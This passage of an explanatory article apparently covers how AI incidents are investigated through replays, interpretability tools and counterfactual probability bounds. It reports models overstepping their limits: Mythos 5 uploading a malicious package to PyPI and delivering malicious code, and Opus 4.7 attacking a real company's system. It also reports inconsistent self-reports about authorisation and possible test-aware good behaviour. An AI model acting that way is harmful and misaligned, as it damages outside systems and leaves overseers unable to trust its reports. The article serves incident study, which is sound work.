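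Replaying the same text with other models tests how much the weights contribute. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the record from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The record alone therefore does not explain the attack.

In AISI's wider evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Nobody has established what in training made the difference, and AISI had no detailed information about Anthropic's training. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. AISI can't rule out that newer models behaved well because they suspected a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs.

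### Looking inside the model after another incident

The AISI researchers worked only with text, namely summaries, written reasoning and answers. Anthropic had also examined internal states in its assessment of other incidents, published in September 2026. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had been wrongly told in its prompt that it had no internet access.

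In July, Anthropic attributed this attack to the model's belief that its targets were simulated. It based this explanation on the model's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly wrote that they were. In September, the company wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It changed its view because of tests that did not assume the reasoning was accurate.

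Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model's reasoning during the run had clearly identified only about 1% as such. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence in isolation, but rarely did so during the run.

In replays from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of runs, and in 88% when signs of a real system were added. It acted outside its intended environment in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet ended uploads by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

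The model's own recent actions seem to have mattered too. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came last, but in 40% when three of the model's turns followed it.

Anthropic used two tools to read the internal states. The first, a natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in a paragraph of text. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the description included a signal that the environment was real. The second tool scores a word by comparing an activation with the average activation that precedes that word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

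Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own, and that seems right. The first tool can invent things, and the second found only a small difference. In some descriptions, the model was "building a justification for continuing", but it was writing an argument for continuing at that moment, so the tool may just have described the text. Both tools only read internal states, so they don't show whether any unspoken doubt affected the upload.

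In another case from the same assessment, an independent test supported a model's self-report. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Its reasoning described the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. In replays, further signs that the company was real made no difference to the model's behavior, while signs that the model had no permission did, as expected if that reasoning explained the attack.

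| Addition to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Answers to questions were less stable than this. When asked whether it had authorisation, Opus 4.7 said yes in 75% of samples. When then asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none. An investigator who asked only one of these questions would have misjudged how firmly the model assumed it was authorised.

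### From rates to one past action

Replays give rates, whereas an investigation usually concerns one run. Suppose the action occurs in a share $p$ of replays of the original record and in a share $q$ after some change. Given that the action did occur in the original run, the probability that the change would have prevented it lies between two limits, which Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived in 2000:

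$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p-q}{p}\right) \le P(\text{prevented}) \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{1-q}{p}\right)$$

For the notice in the Opus 4.7 case, $p$ is 0.69 and $q$ is 0.23, so the probability is at least 67%. The missing notice therefore probably made a difference to the actual attack.

The registration record hardly changed the attack rate, but it could still have changed the outcome of many runs. The chance that it would have prevented a given attack is between 3% and 48%. Out of 100 runs, it might have prevented 33 attacks and started 31 others, and the overall rates would be the same as those observed. An investigator could narrow the range by reusing the original random draws, at least until the first token that differs. After that, the draws no longer apply to the same choices.

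A cause can also be necessary in one run and still rarely produce its effect. An internal Anthropic model had broken into outside systems and then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. In replays from that point, it stopped only 5.5% of the time, and it never stopped when the name was fictitious. Taken at face value, these rates put the lower limit on the probability of necessity at 100%, so the model almost certainly needed to see the real name to stop in the original run. The low stopping rate also means that the original stop was lucky. An investigator with only the transcript would probably have credited the model with more caution than it had.

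All of this assumes that the replays work like the original run, with the same weights, the same sampling settings and believable tool results. Anthropic also warns that a replay includes the original run's earlier steps, so a model may continue misbehaviour that it would not have started.

Replaying an incident with changes to the text can identify which information mattered, but it doesn't locate the internal state that carried that information. A model's self-reports can suggest what to change, as Opus 4.7's reasoning did. They should not count as confirmation, because the model's explanation can be wrong and its answers vary with how the question is asked.

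Internal measurements, unlike the other two, can describe the original run rather than a sample of similar ones, because running the recorded text through the same weights again reproduces the model's states almost exactly. To show that a state produced the action, the investigator would still have to intervene on it, as researchers did with the tool-call vector.

The investigator's choice of action also matters. Mythos 5 decided to upload a package to PyPI at around action 70 and published one at around action 1,400. At around action 870, the harness replaced the conversation with a summary, so the keys and values stored from the original decision were no longer available. After that, the decision could affect the upload only through what the model had written down and what it had already done. The upload call came more than a thousand actions after the model made the plan, and a search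 for the state behind that call would find one that arose from reading the summary.
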